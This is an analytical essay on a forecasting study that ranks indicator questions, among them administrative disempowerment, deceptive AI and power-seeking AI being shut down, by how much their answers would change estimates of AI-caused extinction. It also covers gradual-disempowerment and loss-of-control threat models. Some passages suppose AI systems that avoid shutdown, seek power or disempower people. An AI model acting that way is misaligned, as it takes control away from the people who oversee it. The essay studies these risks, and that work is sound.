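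The experts' averages of 16.8% for extinction, 37% for the event and 1.9 for the relative risk are at least possible, but they are misleading. Someone who held those views would move their extinction estimate to 32% after a "yes" and 8% after a "no", giving a POM of about 10%, whereas the mean of the experts' own scores was 1.26%. One expert gave the event only a 5% chance but would have tripled their estimate if it happened, so a large update again came with a low probability. The 16.8% is also the average for all eleven experts, and only five of them answered this question.

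McCaslin and colleagues warn in a footnote that readers will get the wrong answer if they calculate a question's value from the diagram for the experts. In the diagram, they multiply the group's average estimate by its average relative risk. For the actual value, they calculated each person's POM first and then averaged the scores, which is the right order for measuring how useful a question is to a typical member of the group.

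Averaging everyone's value for P(c) × P(U|c), then dividing by the average P(c), gives a group forecast of P(U|c) that obeys the rule. Averaging relative risks does not. For example, two people both put P(U) at 0.1%. The first gives an event a 0.5% chance and would raise P(U) to 10% if it happened. The second gives it an 18% chance and would leave P(U) unchanged. Their average relative risk is about 50, but the corrected method gives a group relative risk of 3.7. It gives less weight to the first person's conditional forecast, which makes sense because the event, if it happened, would be evidence in favour of the person who had thought it more likely.

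Averaging relative risks can also mislead when people would update in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If they did, a worried participant, under the pseudonym Ume, would have lowered their risk forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system willing to show testers such abilities would probably be aligned. Gus, a sceptic, would have raised his from 0.5% to 5%. By the formula, the question has a POM of about 7% for Ume and 9% for Gus. But their relative risks are 0.05 and 10, which average about 5, so the news looks alarming overall even though Ume would find it reassuring. The mean gives more weight to increases in risk because a relative risk can rise far above 1 but can't fall below 0.

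### One person in a mean of eight

Averaging POM scores avoids the impossible numbers, but one person's score can still dominate the result. The superforecasters' mean for administrative disempowerment was 3.55%, but one score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without the 25% score, the question would have fallen from first to fifth among the eight questions that resolve by 2030, assuming the other questions kept their averages.

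McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean, arguing that in a sample this small, an apparent outlier may represent a real group in the wider population. If one superforecaster in eight thinks an event is a crucial sign, that is worth knowing, and it would be lost in a median. On every question, at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer. On administrative disempowerment, three of the eight would not have updated at all.

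This is less convincing because the superforecaster's view changed. About two months earlier, they had given quick answers to the same question, worded identically, and their POM was 1.8%. They may have thought harder the second time, but a faction should have roughly the same opinion in July as in May. The sensitivity to P(c) is another reason for doubt. Changing that one person's P(c) from 0.5% to 0.1% would have reduced the *group's* mean from 3.55% to about 1%, and changing it to 1% would have raised the mean to nearly 8%.

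As one of two checks on the means, the researchers converted each person's scores into z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a question is above or below that person's own average. This prevents people who give every question a high score from having more influence than others. By this measure, administrative disempowerment falls to third among the superforecasters' 2030 questions, with an average z-score of 0.13. The question about cheap extinction-level pathogens comes first with 0.57, although nobody gave it a POM above 5.2%. It was the question that superforecasters most agreed was informative. For the experts, administrative disempowerment stays first, with 0.94.

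The z-scores are especially useful for the experts, because each expert saw only three or six randomly chosen questions, and a generous scorer could otherwise raise the ratings of those questions. They only partly solve the problem. An expert's average still depends on which questions they saw, so a middling question will get a high z-score if the other two are rated low. And with only three questions, no z-score can be much higher than 1, however highly the expert rates a question, while a superforecaster who rated thirteen could give one question a z-score above 3.

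The other check was a resampling simulation, in which a computer drew many new samples from the answers already collected and recalculated the results each time. McCaslin and colleagues counted how often each question beat each of the others and called the percentage "pairwise wins". Administrative disempowerment won 83% of its comparisons, the highest figure among the superforecasters' 2030 questions. For the later dates, ranking questions by pairwise wins gave a different order from ranking them by mean POM. A question about AI causing more than a million deaths, followed by an ineffective response, had a mean POM of 6.34% but won only 67% of its comparisons. A question about developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI had a mean of 1.59% and won 87%.

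The figure of 67% is about what one would expect if the question's high value depends on one person's answer. Seven superforecasters answered the question. The usual procedure draws seven answers at random and can draw the same one more than once, so it misses any given person's answer in 34% of the samples. The question therefore does well in the roughly two-thirds of samples that include that one person's answer, and badly in the rest.

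Resampling cannot show what other superforecasters would think, since it only reuses answers from the same seven or eight people. McCaslin and colleagues also tested the differences between the questions' mean scores directly. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference was statistically significant in either group (every p-value was 1). The rankings are best read as a list of candidates whose order could easily change.

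### Questions that settle disagreements

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. To find the ones that would, the researchers use the value of discrimination (VOD). They start by measuring how far apart two people, a and b, are at present. Since nobody knows which of them is right, they count the divergence in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

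VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after the answer:

VOD = D now − [P*(c) × D after "yes" + (1 − P*(c)) × D after "no"]

P*(c) is a compromise between their two probabilities for the event. It comes from the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product). A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less. Dividing VOD by the current D gives the percentage of the disagreement that the question would remove. D is the sum of the two directions, but using their average would give the same percentage.

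Here is a made-up example:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction after "yes" | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of extinction after "no" | 10% | 0.4% |

Ana's odds on the event are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9. The geometric mean of their odds is 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. Their disagreement is 0.61 now, and would be 0.46 after a "yes" and 0.31 after a "no". The expected disagreement is 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.31, or about 0.34. The VOD is the reduction of 0.27, so the question would remove about 43% of their disagreement. Real questions remove much less, and one of the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found would remove about 5%.

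The VOD in the example is positive because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely the event is. Consistent forecasters never expect their own forecasts to change on average. But Ana, who thinks a "yes" is quite likely, expects the answer to surprise Ben and shift his forecast, and Ben expects the same for Ana. If they agreed on P(c), neither could expect the other's forecast to change on average, and the VOD could not be positive. Suppose they both put the event at 50% and Ben would stay at 1% whatever happened. The question would be just as informative to Ana as before, but the VOD would be about −7%, because the gap between their forecasts would widen more after a "yes" than it would narrow after a "no".

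Anyone who wants to settle an argument about AI risk should look for questions whose answers the two sides predict differently. That rules out many questions that one side, or even both, would find very informative.

### Information and decisions

Forecasters borrowed the term "value of information", which already had an established meaning. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) describes it as a decision-theoretic framework for estimating the value of learning more. The accompanying book is about health economics, where the decision might be whether to pay for a new treatment. In this sense, the value of an answer is how much better you expect to do by choosing after you hear it than by choosing now. An answer is worth nothing if you would make the same choice whatever it turned out to be, even if it would change your beliefs a lot.

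Suppose a government can pay 5 units for a safeguard that would certainly prevent a disaster costing 100. It should pay if the chance of disaster is above 5%. An official who holds the experts' average views on administrative disempowerment would start at 16.8% and move to 32% or 8%, depending on the answer. This official would pay in every case, so the question is worth nothing to them, despite its POM of 10%. Another official starts at 4%, gives some event a 25% chance, and would move to 6% if it happened and 3.3% if it did not. This question has a POM of 0.9%, but it can change the official's decision, because they would pay at 6% and not at 4%. Knowing the answer therefore lowers the expected cost from 4 units to 3.75.

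One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are much too high. For somebody who thinks that way, a question whose answer moved the estimate from one figure to the other would have a very high VOI but wouldn't change what they did.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that if the distant outcome matters for policy, an indicator also matters, in proportion to how strongly it is related to the outcome and how likely people are to observe it. That seems right as a rule of thumb when nobody knows which decisions will come up, but it is less helpful to someone with a particular decision to make. The formula also ignores when the question resolves. A question that resolves in 2070 can have the same VOI as one that resolves in 2030, even if 2070 is too late to act.

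This VOI is one of several ways to measure a question's effect on belief. The documentation for Jackson's software, *voi package*, separates information for decisions from information for estimation, and measures the second by the expected reduction in the variance of an uncertain quantity. For the superforecaster with the 25% score, that measure gives about 5%. It can also change the order of the questions. In the earlier table, the event necessary for extinction scores 12% and the unlikely, worrying one scores 9%. Measured by variance, the order reverses, with scores of 1.0% and 1.8%, because variance gives more weight to large jumps and less to the difference between a small risk and none.

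## How the questions are filtered and joined into a tree

A careful rating took a forecaster about 20 minutes, so rating all 75 questions would have taken 25 hours. Many of the questions also overlapped. McCaslin and colleagues therefore used quick ratings to shorten the list and collected careful ratings only for the questions that remained. They then built a tree by asking about combinations of four high-scoring questions.

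### One minute per question

In the quick round, around May 2023, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question and gave P(c) and P(U|c). McCaslin and colleagues, who call these "short-fuse" forecasts, ranked the questions by the superforecasters' median VOI.

Five of the researchers' teammates and collaborators, who knew the concerned experts' views well, took the experts' place in this round. Each stand-in ranked their top ten questions for each of the three levels of the tree and gave quick probability estimates for only those questions. The researchers combined the lists by ranked-choice voting.

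For each of two periods, up to 2030 and 2031–2070, the researchers took the superforecasters' top question, the stand-ins' top two, and the question with the highest value of discrimination (VOD) between the groups. They also drew one question per period at random from those that both groups had placed in the bottom half, to check whether the filter was discarding good questions. They added one more 2030 question because both groups rated it fairly highly. The most upvoted AI question on Metaculus for each period brought the total to 13 questions, 11 of them from the interviews.

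The same eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions in July 2023, which would have taken over four hours at the suggested pace. They had already spent a long time debating AI risk with worried experts in a separate project. Eleven concerned experts also took part. They had less time, so each chose a survey of either three or six randomly selected questions. They gave 63 ratings in all, so ten of them probably took the longer survey, but each question got only four to six answers from them.

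In a later supplementary survey, seven superforecasters rated eight more questions from public platforms and two interview questions that the researchers had dropped after the quick round. In total, superforecasters carefully rated 13 of the 75 interview questions, and experts carefully rated 11. The other 62 received only quick ratings.

### How well the quick ratings held up

The table shows mean POM, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove, for the 13 interview questions.

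| Question | Why the researchers included it | Superforecasters, quick | Superforecasters, full | Experts, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | | | | |
| Administrative disempowerment | Highest VOD | 0.26% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue | Stand-ins' first choice | 0% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Cheap extinction-level pathogens | Superforecasters' first choice | 7.84% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Deceptive AI | Fairly high with both groups | 1.32% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
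| AI in nuclear arms | Dropped, then restored | 1.66% | 0.68% | – |
| AI arms race | Stand-ins' second choice | 0.12% | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| AI making purchases by itself | Random, from bottom half | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| **By 2050 or 2070** | | | | |
| Mass deaths, ineffective response | Dropped, then restored | 6.82% | 6.34% | – |
| Power-seeking AI shut down | Superforecasters' first choice | 1.71% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
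| High investment, low safety | Stand-ins' second choice | 0.38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI | Highest VOD | 0.71% | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI in executive roles | Stand-ins' first choice | 0.56% | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| Failing institutions | Random, from bottom half | 0.004% | 0.26% | 0.25% |

The revenue question is the clearest failure of the quick round. Every superforecaster's quick answers gave it a score of zero, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the full survey. A filter based on the superforecasters alone would have removed it, but the stand-ins had ranked it first. Its mean of 1.68% may exaggerate how much the superforecasters changed their minds, because its average z-score was slightly below zero, so the group as a whole did not rate it above their other questions.

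Across all the 2030 questions, superforecasters' quick VOI ratings were almost uncorrelated with their full ones (r = 0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.31). Two superforecasters had correlations above 0.8, five had correlations near zero or slightly negative, and the eighth's quick data was missing. The underlying probabilities were slightly more consistent, with correlations of 0.37 for P(c) and 0.2 for P(U|c). Some change was to be expected, because two months had passed between the ratings and the wording of a few questions had changed.

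For the later questions, the quick round could pick out the one or two that a superforecaster cared about most, but it could not put the others in order. The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but one person gave the question about mass deaths a very high score both times, and a single extreme pair of values can push a correlation close to 1 regardless of the other data. Five people had individual correlations of at least 0.9, so most of them did return to the same favourites. For the questions below the top two, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

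People also thought the events were more likely when they had more time. The average P(c) rose from 24% to 31% for the 2030 questions and from 19% to 28% for the later ones. This could change the rankings, since scores are so sensitive to P(c).

The choice of average caused a further problem. In the quick round, the question about mass deaths had the highest mean of the later questions, four times that of the runner-up, but the researchers still dropped it. This was probably because they ranked that round by median, which one enthusiastic respondent out of eight barely affects. They ranked the full survey by mean, and the same respondent's enthusiasm put the question first. If they had used one rule throughout, they would probably have kept the question from the start or never ranked it first.

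The stand-ins did worse than the quick round. The researchers had drawn the question about AI making purchases by itself at random from the bottom half, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the experts' ratings, ahead of both of the stand-ins' choices. Only four experts rated it. McCaslin and colleagues report that the stand-ins' ratings for 2030 had a strong negative correlation with the experts' POM scores and a slight negative one with their z-scores. Agreement was better for the later questions, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 when signs are adjusted so that positive means agreement. The randomly drawn question in that group came last in the experts' ratings, as expected.

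These correlations rest on a handful of questions, most of which were in the survey because somebody had rated them highly. Any filter looks weaker among the questions that passed it than it would across the whole list. Even so, McCaslin and colleagues concede that using stand-ins may have been a substantial mistake, and that many of the 2030 questions they discarded might have beaten the average surveyed question if these experts had seen them. The experts' top question in each period entered the survey because of its VOD, not because the stand-ins had ranked it first. The study's top-ranked questions are therefore only the best of a small and somewhat arbitrary selection.

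### Why the best questions may not make the best set

Even perfect ratings of individual questions would not be enough to choose which ones to use together, because two informative questions may give a forecaster nearly the same information.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 equally likely futures, of which 100 end in extinction:

- AI systems freeze many bank accounts in 60 of the extinction futures and 90 of the 900 others.
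- AI systems cut many people off the internet equally often, and usually in the same futures. Both events happen in 55 of the extinction futures and 80 of the others.
- Cheap extinction-level pathogens become feasible in 50 of the extinction futures and 90 of the others, independently of the bank accounts within each group.

| Questions answered | POM |
|---|---|
| Bank accounts | 19% |
| Internet access | 19% |
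| Pathogens | 13% |
| Bank accounts and internet access | 21% |
| Bank accounts and pathogens | 30% |

The two best single questions are about bank accounts and internet access, but once the first is answered, the second would add only two percentage points. The pathogen question is worse on its own, but asking it second instead would add eleven points.

One remedy is to choose questions one at a time, each time taking the one that adds most to those already chosen. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that this "greedy" method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size if returns diminish, meaning that a question never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. Information about extinction has diminishing returns if the questions are independent of one another within the futures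 that end in extinction and within those that don't, as the questions about bank accounts and pathogens are in the example. Their joint score of 30% is a little less than the sum of their separate scores.

Real indicators can break the condition. Suppose war is certain if exactly one of two rival states builds some weapon and impossible otherwise, and each state independently has a 50% chance of building it. Learning what one state did leaves the chance of war at 50%, but learning what both did reveals whether war will happen. A greedy search would assign no value to either question and might never pick them. Hamilton's *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* (1987) gives an extreme statistical case in which two variables that each have almost no correlation with an outcome together predict it perfectly.

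Correlation between two signs can be an advantage. Kontoyiannis and Lucena, in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, compare two equally noisy observations of a signal and find that correlated observations are often worth more than independent ones. Even when questions are independent, the best single question may not belong in the best set. In *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (1974), Cover constructed a case in which one experiment is the best if you can run only one, but if you can run two, running the other one twice is better. He judged experiments by the chance of a wrong conclusion, so the result does not carry over directly to POM.

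Returns may not diminish for decisions either. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, point out that it may take several observations to convince someone to act differently. For example, suppose an official puts the risk at 2% and will pay for a safeguard only if it is above 5%. If either of two warnings alone would raise the estimate to 4%, and both together would raise it to 8%, asking about only one is worth nothing to the official, but asking about both may be worth something.

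McCaslin and colleagues checked for redundancy by eye, excluding questions that closely resembled a higher-ranked one. They then chose the final four by their separate scores. Some overlap probably remained. For example, an AI system taking control of financial accounts could justify a "yes" on power-seeking, and the same incident might freeze enough assets to count as administrative disempowerment.

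### Sixteen scenarios

The researchers had to ask about the final four questions together to find out how they interact, because multiplying the separate ratings does not work. The superforecasters' average relative risks were 13.4 for administrative disempowerment, 1.9 for cheap pathogens, 23.2 for mass deaths and 2.4 for power-seeking. Their product is about 1,400, which would raise a 0.25% chance of extinction to about 350%. This happens partly because the four events overlap as evidence and partly because averages of relative risks are already inflated.

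To choose the four questions, the researchers took the top question by POM and the top question by z-score in each period. This gave administrative disempowerment and pathogens for 2030, and mass deaths and the question on high investment with low safety for the later period. But they replaced the investment question with power-seeking, which had a slightly lower z-score (0.53 against 0.67) but a higher POM and did better in the resampling simulation.

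Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers. Between February and May 2024, seven superforecasters filled in a spreadsheet with two probabilities for each combination: the chance of that scenario and the chance of extinction if it came about. The sixteen scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%. The spreadsheet also showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied:

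P(U) = P(s₁) × P(U|s₁) + … + P(s₁₆) × P(U|s₁₆)

where s₁ to s₁₆ are the scenarios. The superforecasters could see their earlier forecasts while they worked and could revise their probabilities for the individual questions afterwards. The task was demanding, and every extra question would double its length, so five questions would need 32 scenarios and ten would need 1,024.

The answers are enough to fill in every branch of a tree. The chance that both cheap pathogens and mass deaths occur is the sum of the probabilities of the four scenarios that include both, which differ only in the answers on disempowerment and power-seeking. The risk of extinction at the end of that branch is the average of the risks in those four scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The multiplier is that risk divided by the overall risk.

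McCaslin and colleagues used this method to publish a simplified two-question tree alongside the full one. The superforecasters put a 2.82% chance on both feasible pathogens and mass deaths, and in that case their estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%, or 6.6 times as high. Despite its low probability, this branch accounts for nearly a fifth of the total risk. If neither event happened, their estimate would roughly halve. The superforecasters seem to treat the two events as nearly independent, because their earlier separate forecasts of 39% and 6% would give a 2.3% chance of both if the events were unrelated.

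In the full tree, if all four warnings came true, the risk would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none did, it would be 0.3 times as high, or about 0.3%. Two of the questions resolve by 2030, which will let a reader rule out twelve of the sixteen scenarios and compare the remaining four.

All four warnings together multiply the risk by less than administrative disempowerment or mass deaths did separately, mostly because the researchers averaged the figures differently. The separate figures are means of individual relative risks, so one person's answers can inflate them. For the tree, the researchers averaged the probabilities first and calculated the multipliers from those averages, which gives more weight to people whose initial estimates of extinction risk are high.

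It therefore matters who those people were. The starting risk in the tree is 0.94%, whereas the average in July 2023 was 0.25%. Two of the seven had since raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios, may have changed their minds. The other five did not change their estimates.

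The revisions explain most of the rise, but apparently not all of it. Eight estimates that average 0.25% sum to 2 percentage points, and the revisions raise that sum to 5.5, so the seven people who answered cannot have averaged much more than 0.8%. The rest of the rise probably comes from averaging the chance of each scenario separately from the risk within it. This overstates the total if the people who find a scenario most dangerous also think it least likely.

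The forecaster who gave 4.2% accounts for about three-quarters of the group's combined estimate, so the multipliers probably reflect that person's reasoning much more than anyone else's. The 4.2% estimate was also close to the 5% that nearly all the concerned experts had given as a minimum.

### The experts' diagram

McCaslin and colleagues' diagram for the concerned experts looks similar, but they acknowledge that it is not a true conditional tree. It shows the highest-scoring question for each of three dates: administrative disempowerment by 2030, power-seeking by 2050 and the absence of aligned AGI by 2070. Each question has two updated probabilities of extinction below it, based on the group averages. A "yes" on administrative disempowerment produces the largest increase, multiplying the probability by 1.9, and a "no" on power-seeking produces the largest decrease, multiplying it by 0.6.

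Nobody asked the experts about combinations of answers, and different experts answered each question, so the diagram cannot be read as a sequence from one date to the next. Multiplying the relative risks across dates would count some of the same evidence more than once. With a starting estimate of about 17% and average relative risks of 1.9, 1.4 and 1.5, it would give an estimate of 68% after three bad answers. A real tree would require the same experts to work through every combination, and McCaslin and colleagues had already found experts much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them.

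## Loss of human administrative control as an indicator

Administrative disempowerment got the highest rating of any 2030 question in both groups, but the forecasters rated a slightly different event from the one the expert had proposed. In the expert's prompt, as McCaslin and colleagues recorded it, AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny in some important administrative domain", for example through a blacklist or watchlist. The lockout also had to cause significant harm, and the response had to be inadequate, such as a clumsy workaround or "security theater" (measures that look reassuring but protect nobody). The expert was worried about institutions failing to correct the harm as much as about the software.

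### The five criteria

The question writers turned the expert's "important administrative domain" into five specific domains. The question resolves "yes" if AI systems cross the threshold for any of these domains, in any country, by 2030.

| Domain | People or assets affected | Minimum time | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | At least 1% of the population, or domestic holdings worth at least 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20; several Chinese banks froze over $5 billion in 2022 |
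| Voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction |
| Movement | More than 3% of residents | 3 months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
| Internet access | More than 10% of the population | 3 months | None |
| Housing or work | More than 5% of citizens, through legal restrictions | 1 year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

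The reference cases help forecasters judge how demanding each threshold is. The No Fly List would have to be about 120 times as long to cover 3% of Americans, and the Chinese banks would have had to freeze about 18 times as much money. The British account freezes of 2019/20 come much closer. One per cent of the UK population is about 670,000 people, so these freezes would have met the threshold if each account had a different owner, more than four in five of the freezes had lasted a year, and AI systems had been responsible.

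Because the thresholds are percentages of a single country's population, a very small event could also resolve the question "yes". Nauru has about 12,000 people, so an AI system that blocked 120 of them from accessing their savings for a year would meet the asset criterion, but few people would raise their estimate of extinction risk as a result.

Of the five criteria, only the asset criterion requires that an organisation in the same country deployed the AI system or contracted for it. This condition fits the expert's concern with institutions, but it excludes a system that escapes from a foreign developer and freezes accounts, which many people would find more alarming. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* drops the condition and requires credible sources to report the event, so the market and the original question could resolve differently.

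### What the rewriting removed

None of the five criteria mentions harm or the quality of the response. The minimum times partly make up for this, because people who still cannot reach their money after a year have probably suffered, and any response has not worked. But the voting criterion requires only one election. And if a government ordered the restriction, its persistence shows that the policy is working as intended, not that anyone has failed to correct an error.

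The writers may have dropped the two conditions to make a "yes" more likely, but they could have kept the condition about the response. Their question about AI causing more than a million deaths includes such a condition, under which a panel of experts judges whether the world's response has noticeably reduced the risk.

Removing conditions from an event's definition makes the event more likely, but it can make the answer less informative. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the chance of any kind of AI lockout at 16%. A quarter of those lockouts, or 4% of all futures, would also involve serious harm and a failed response, and in that case the forecaster would put the risk of extinction at 10%. A milder lockout would affect the forecast only by showing that the severe kind had not happened.

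| Question | Chance of "yes" | Extinction after "yes" | Extinction after "no" | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout with serious harm and a failed response | 4% | 10% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Any lockout | 16% | 3% | 0.6% | 5% |

The broader question is four times as likely to resolve "yes" but removes less than half as much uncertainty, because most of the "yes" answers are false alarms. Broadening the question would lose less information if the forecaster also found mild lockouts worrying.

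A commenter on Manifold objected that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by "administrative disempowerment", which suggested an AI taking over a national government by manipulation, blackmail, wealth or force. That is a fair complaint about the title, but the expert described blacklists and watchlists, which don't require a takeover. Changing the question to satisfy the commenter would have moved it further from the prompt.

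### What the ratings can support

One superforecaster's score of 25% accounts for most of the group's mean POM of 3.55%. Of the other seven, three would not have changed their estimate of the probability of extinction if the event happened, one would have lowered it, and three would have raised it. The group's averages imply that those three would have raised it by no more than about half on average, for example from 0.25% to less than 0.4%.

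The experts agreed with each other more, but an outlier who gave the event only a 5% chance raised their mean to 1.26%. The other four experts gave the event an average probability of about 45% and would have multiplied their estimates by about 1.6. Five people are still very few. Ranking first among the 2030 questions was also easier than it sounds, because the experts found those questions much less informative than the later ones, with an average POM of 0.63% against 5.9%. Administrative disempowerment came only fifth among all 13 questions in the main survey, and its lead over the other 2030 questions was not statistically significant in either group.

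In both groups, the outlier gave the event a low probability but made a large update on it. The rule that P(c) × P(U|c) cannot exceed P(U) explains only part of this. Someone who gives the event an 18% chance, the average for the other seven superforecasters, can still raise their estimate more than fivefold without breaking the rule, but those seven barely raised theirs.

The question's wording is loose enough that forecasters may have been imagining different events. Someone who pictures AI systems refusing to give back control of the banks will think the event very unlikely and very alarming, while someone who pictures banks using better fraud software will think it fairly likely and barely relevant to extinction. If this happened, the mean POM averages ratings of two different questions, and a "yes" would affect readers differently depending on which event had occurred.

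### Why lost access might point to extinction

A widespread lockout would show how much authority institutions had already handed to software. A bank that lets software freeze accounts without a person's approval has given up an important decision, and so has an election office that lets software strike voters off the roll. A long lockout would also be evidence of how well a society corrects its mistakes. The victims know they have lost access, can complain, and can usually identify the organisation responsible. If they still can't get the decision reversed within a year, there is less reason to expect the same society to catch a dangerous AI system whose mistakes are harder to see.

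The most developed theory of this kind is gradual disempowerment, the subject of a 2025 paper. It starts from the claim that the economy, culture and governments now mostly serve human needs, but nothing guarantees they always will. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because companies need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could remove that need. Companies and governments would face strong competitive pressure to replace people, and once they could function without them, they would have less reason to care what people wanted. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary* describes a possible future in which elections may still take place, but AI bureaucracies have become so complicated that governments can no longer really change anything.

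On this theory, a state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a strong reason to restore their access quickly when they are locked out of banks and jobs. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, and lockouts should become more common and last longer. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power, even if every system did what its operators set it up to do.

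In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and saw what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The comparison shows that a group can start with great advantages and still lose its influence without a violent defeat. But it is weak evidence about what AI systems would do, because the aristocracy lost to other people, who had uses for the old institutions and often married into the old families.

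Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists gradual loss of control and sudden loss of control as two of six catastrophic risks. Chin notes that AI companies' capability tests typically cover sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those tests examine a model before or around its release, but gradual loss of control would depend on how banks, employers and governments used models over many years. A question about people losing access to institutions could therefore pick up a danger that the companies' tests were not designed to find.

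### Why it might not

The theory predicts that people will lose power, but not that they will die. BlueDot Impact compares its imagined future to a human zoo, in which people are still alive. If eight billion people were comfortable but powerless in 2100, the study's ultimate question would resolve "no". The argument for extinction needs the further assumptions that AI-run companies and states would compete with people for land, energy and food, and that people could no longer stop them. Someone who accepts gradual disempowerment but doubts these assumptions could reasonably treat a "yes" on the indicator question as strong evidence about humanity's future but only weak evidence about its survival.

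A lockout also affects a much smaller group than humanity. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment, including individuals losing agency, some people imposing their will on others, and humanity losing its ability to steer. The five criteria measure how many individuals in one country have lost access to something. A dictator who used AI to keep opponents from voting would disempower them but would still control the AI. If a liberal democracy slid into authoritarian rule this way, the criteria would count the lockout, although it is nearly the opposite of people losing control to machines. It could still raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance by giving fewer people control of dangerous technology.

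The wording does not distinguish these cases because it only requires AI to have frozen the assets or to be "responsible" for the restriction. Chin describes a spectrum from risks that come from people to risks that come from AI, depending on how autonomously the system acts. It runs from software carrying out an official's decision to bar someone to a system that chooses its own targets and resists correction. The expert's prompt falls between these, and "responsible" could cover nearly all of the range.

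Bureaucracies shut people out long before they had AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* treats AI models as another means of processing complex information, alongside markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these have to simplify reality to coordinate people at scale. A tax office, for example, sorts households into categories that some households don't fit. On this view, an AI system that freezes the wrong accounts is much like a clerk who follows a bad rule, and the remedies are familiar, such as appeals, audits and courts. A rise in lockouts might then show only that institutions had automated a job they were already doing badly.

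AI may also help the people who are locked out. One proposal for preventing gradual disempowerment is to give everyone an AI representative that argues for their interests. A representative could contest a frozen account within minutes, and if everyone had one, few lockouts would last a year. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, written by a coauthor of the original paper, argues that the idea is worth pursuing, as the original paper recommended, but is not a complete solution. One objection is that purely economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. A representative can faithfully pursue what its owner wants while other AI systems shape those wants. If AI representatives kept lockouts short, the question would resolve "no" even if humanity was still losing its influence over culture and government.

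The most radical outcomes would also require AI systems with enormous power of their own. Software that scores benefit claims can do great harm even if it can't stop a minister from switching it off. A lockout by such software is evidence of bad administration, but only weak evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system.

### Testing the wording on real cases

Two welfare scandals come close to what the expert had in mind. One was Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme that compared welfare payments with annual tax records between 2015 and 2019. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, which made many people with irregular work wrongly appear to have claimed too much. The government demanded money it was not owed from more than 400,000 people, over 1% of the population. It continued the scheme for years despite public complaints, and a royal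 commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Robodebt involved administrative power, serious harm and a poor response, but it would probably not have met the asset criterion. The faulty calculation was simple averaging, which few people would call AI. The 400,000 cases were spread over several years. A demand for payment does not by itself stop someone from accessing their savings, although the government did take some of the money directly from tax refunds.

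AI was more clearly involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims to check. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The case is a good example of officials trusting a system they did not question enough, but it would not resolve "yes" either. Officials made the demands, under rules that were harsh before any model was involved, and the number of parents known to be affected at the time was far below one per cent of the Dutch population (about 175,000 people).

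China's national internet filtering system has kept hundreds of millions of people from using many foreign websites for well over a decade, so it easily passes the threshold of 10% of the population for three months. It is less clear whether AI is responsible. Censors can block a list of banned addresses without AI. Machine learning can help them recognise forbidden text or disguised traffic, but the government still decides what to forbid and would go on blocking sites without machine learning. The criterion also covers only those parts of the internet that are "not illegal at the time of restriction", and it is unclear whether a site that the state has ordered providers to block counts as illegal.

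If filtering of this kind counted, the answer would arguably have been "yes" before anyone made a forecast. The superforecasters' average probability of 16% suggests that most of them either read "responsible" more narrowly or did not think of this case. Forecasters would also learn almost nothing from a "yes" on this basis, because they already knew about Chinese censorship when they estimated the risk of extinction.

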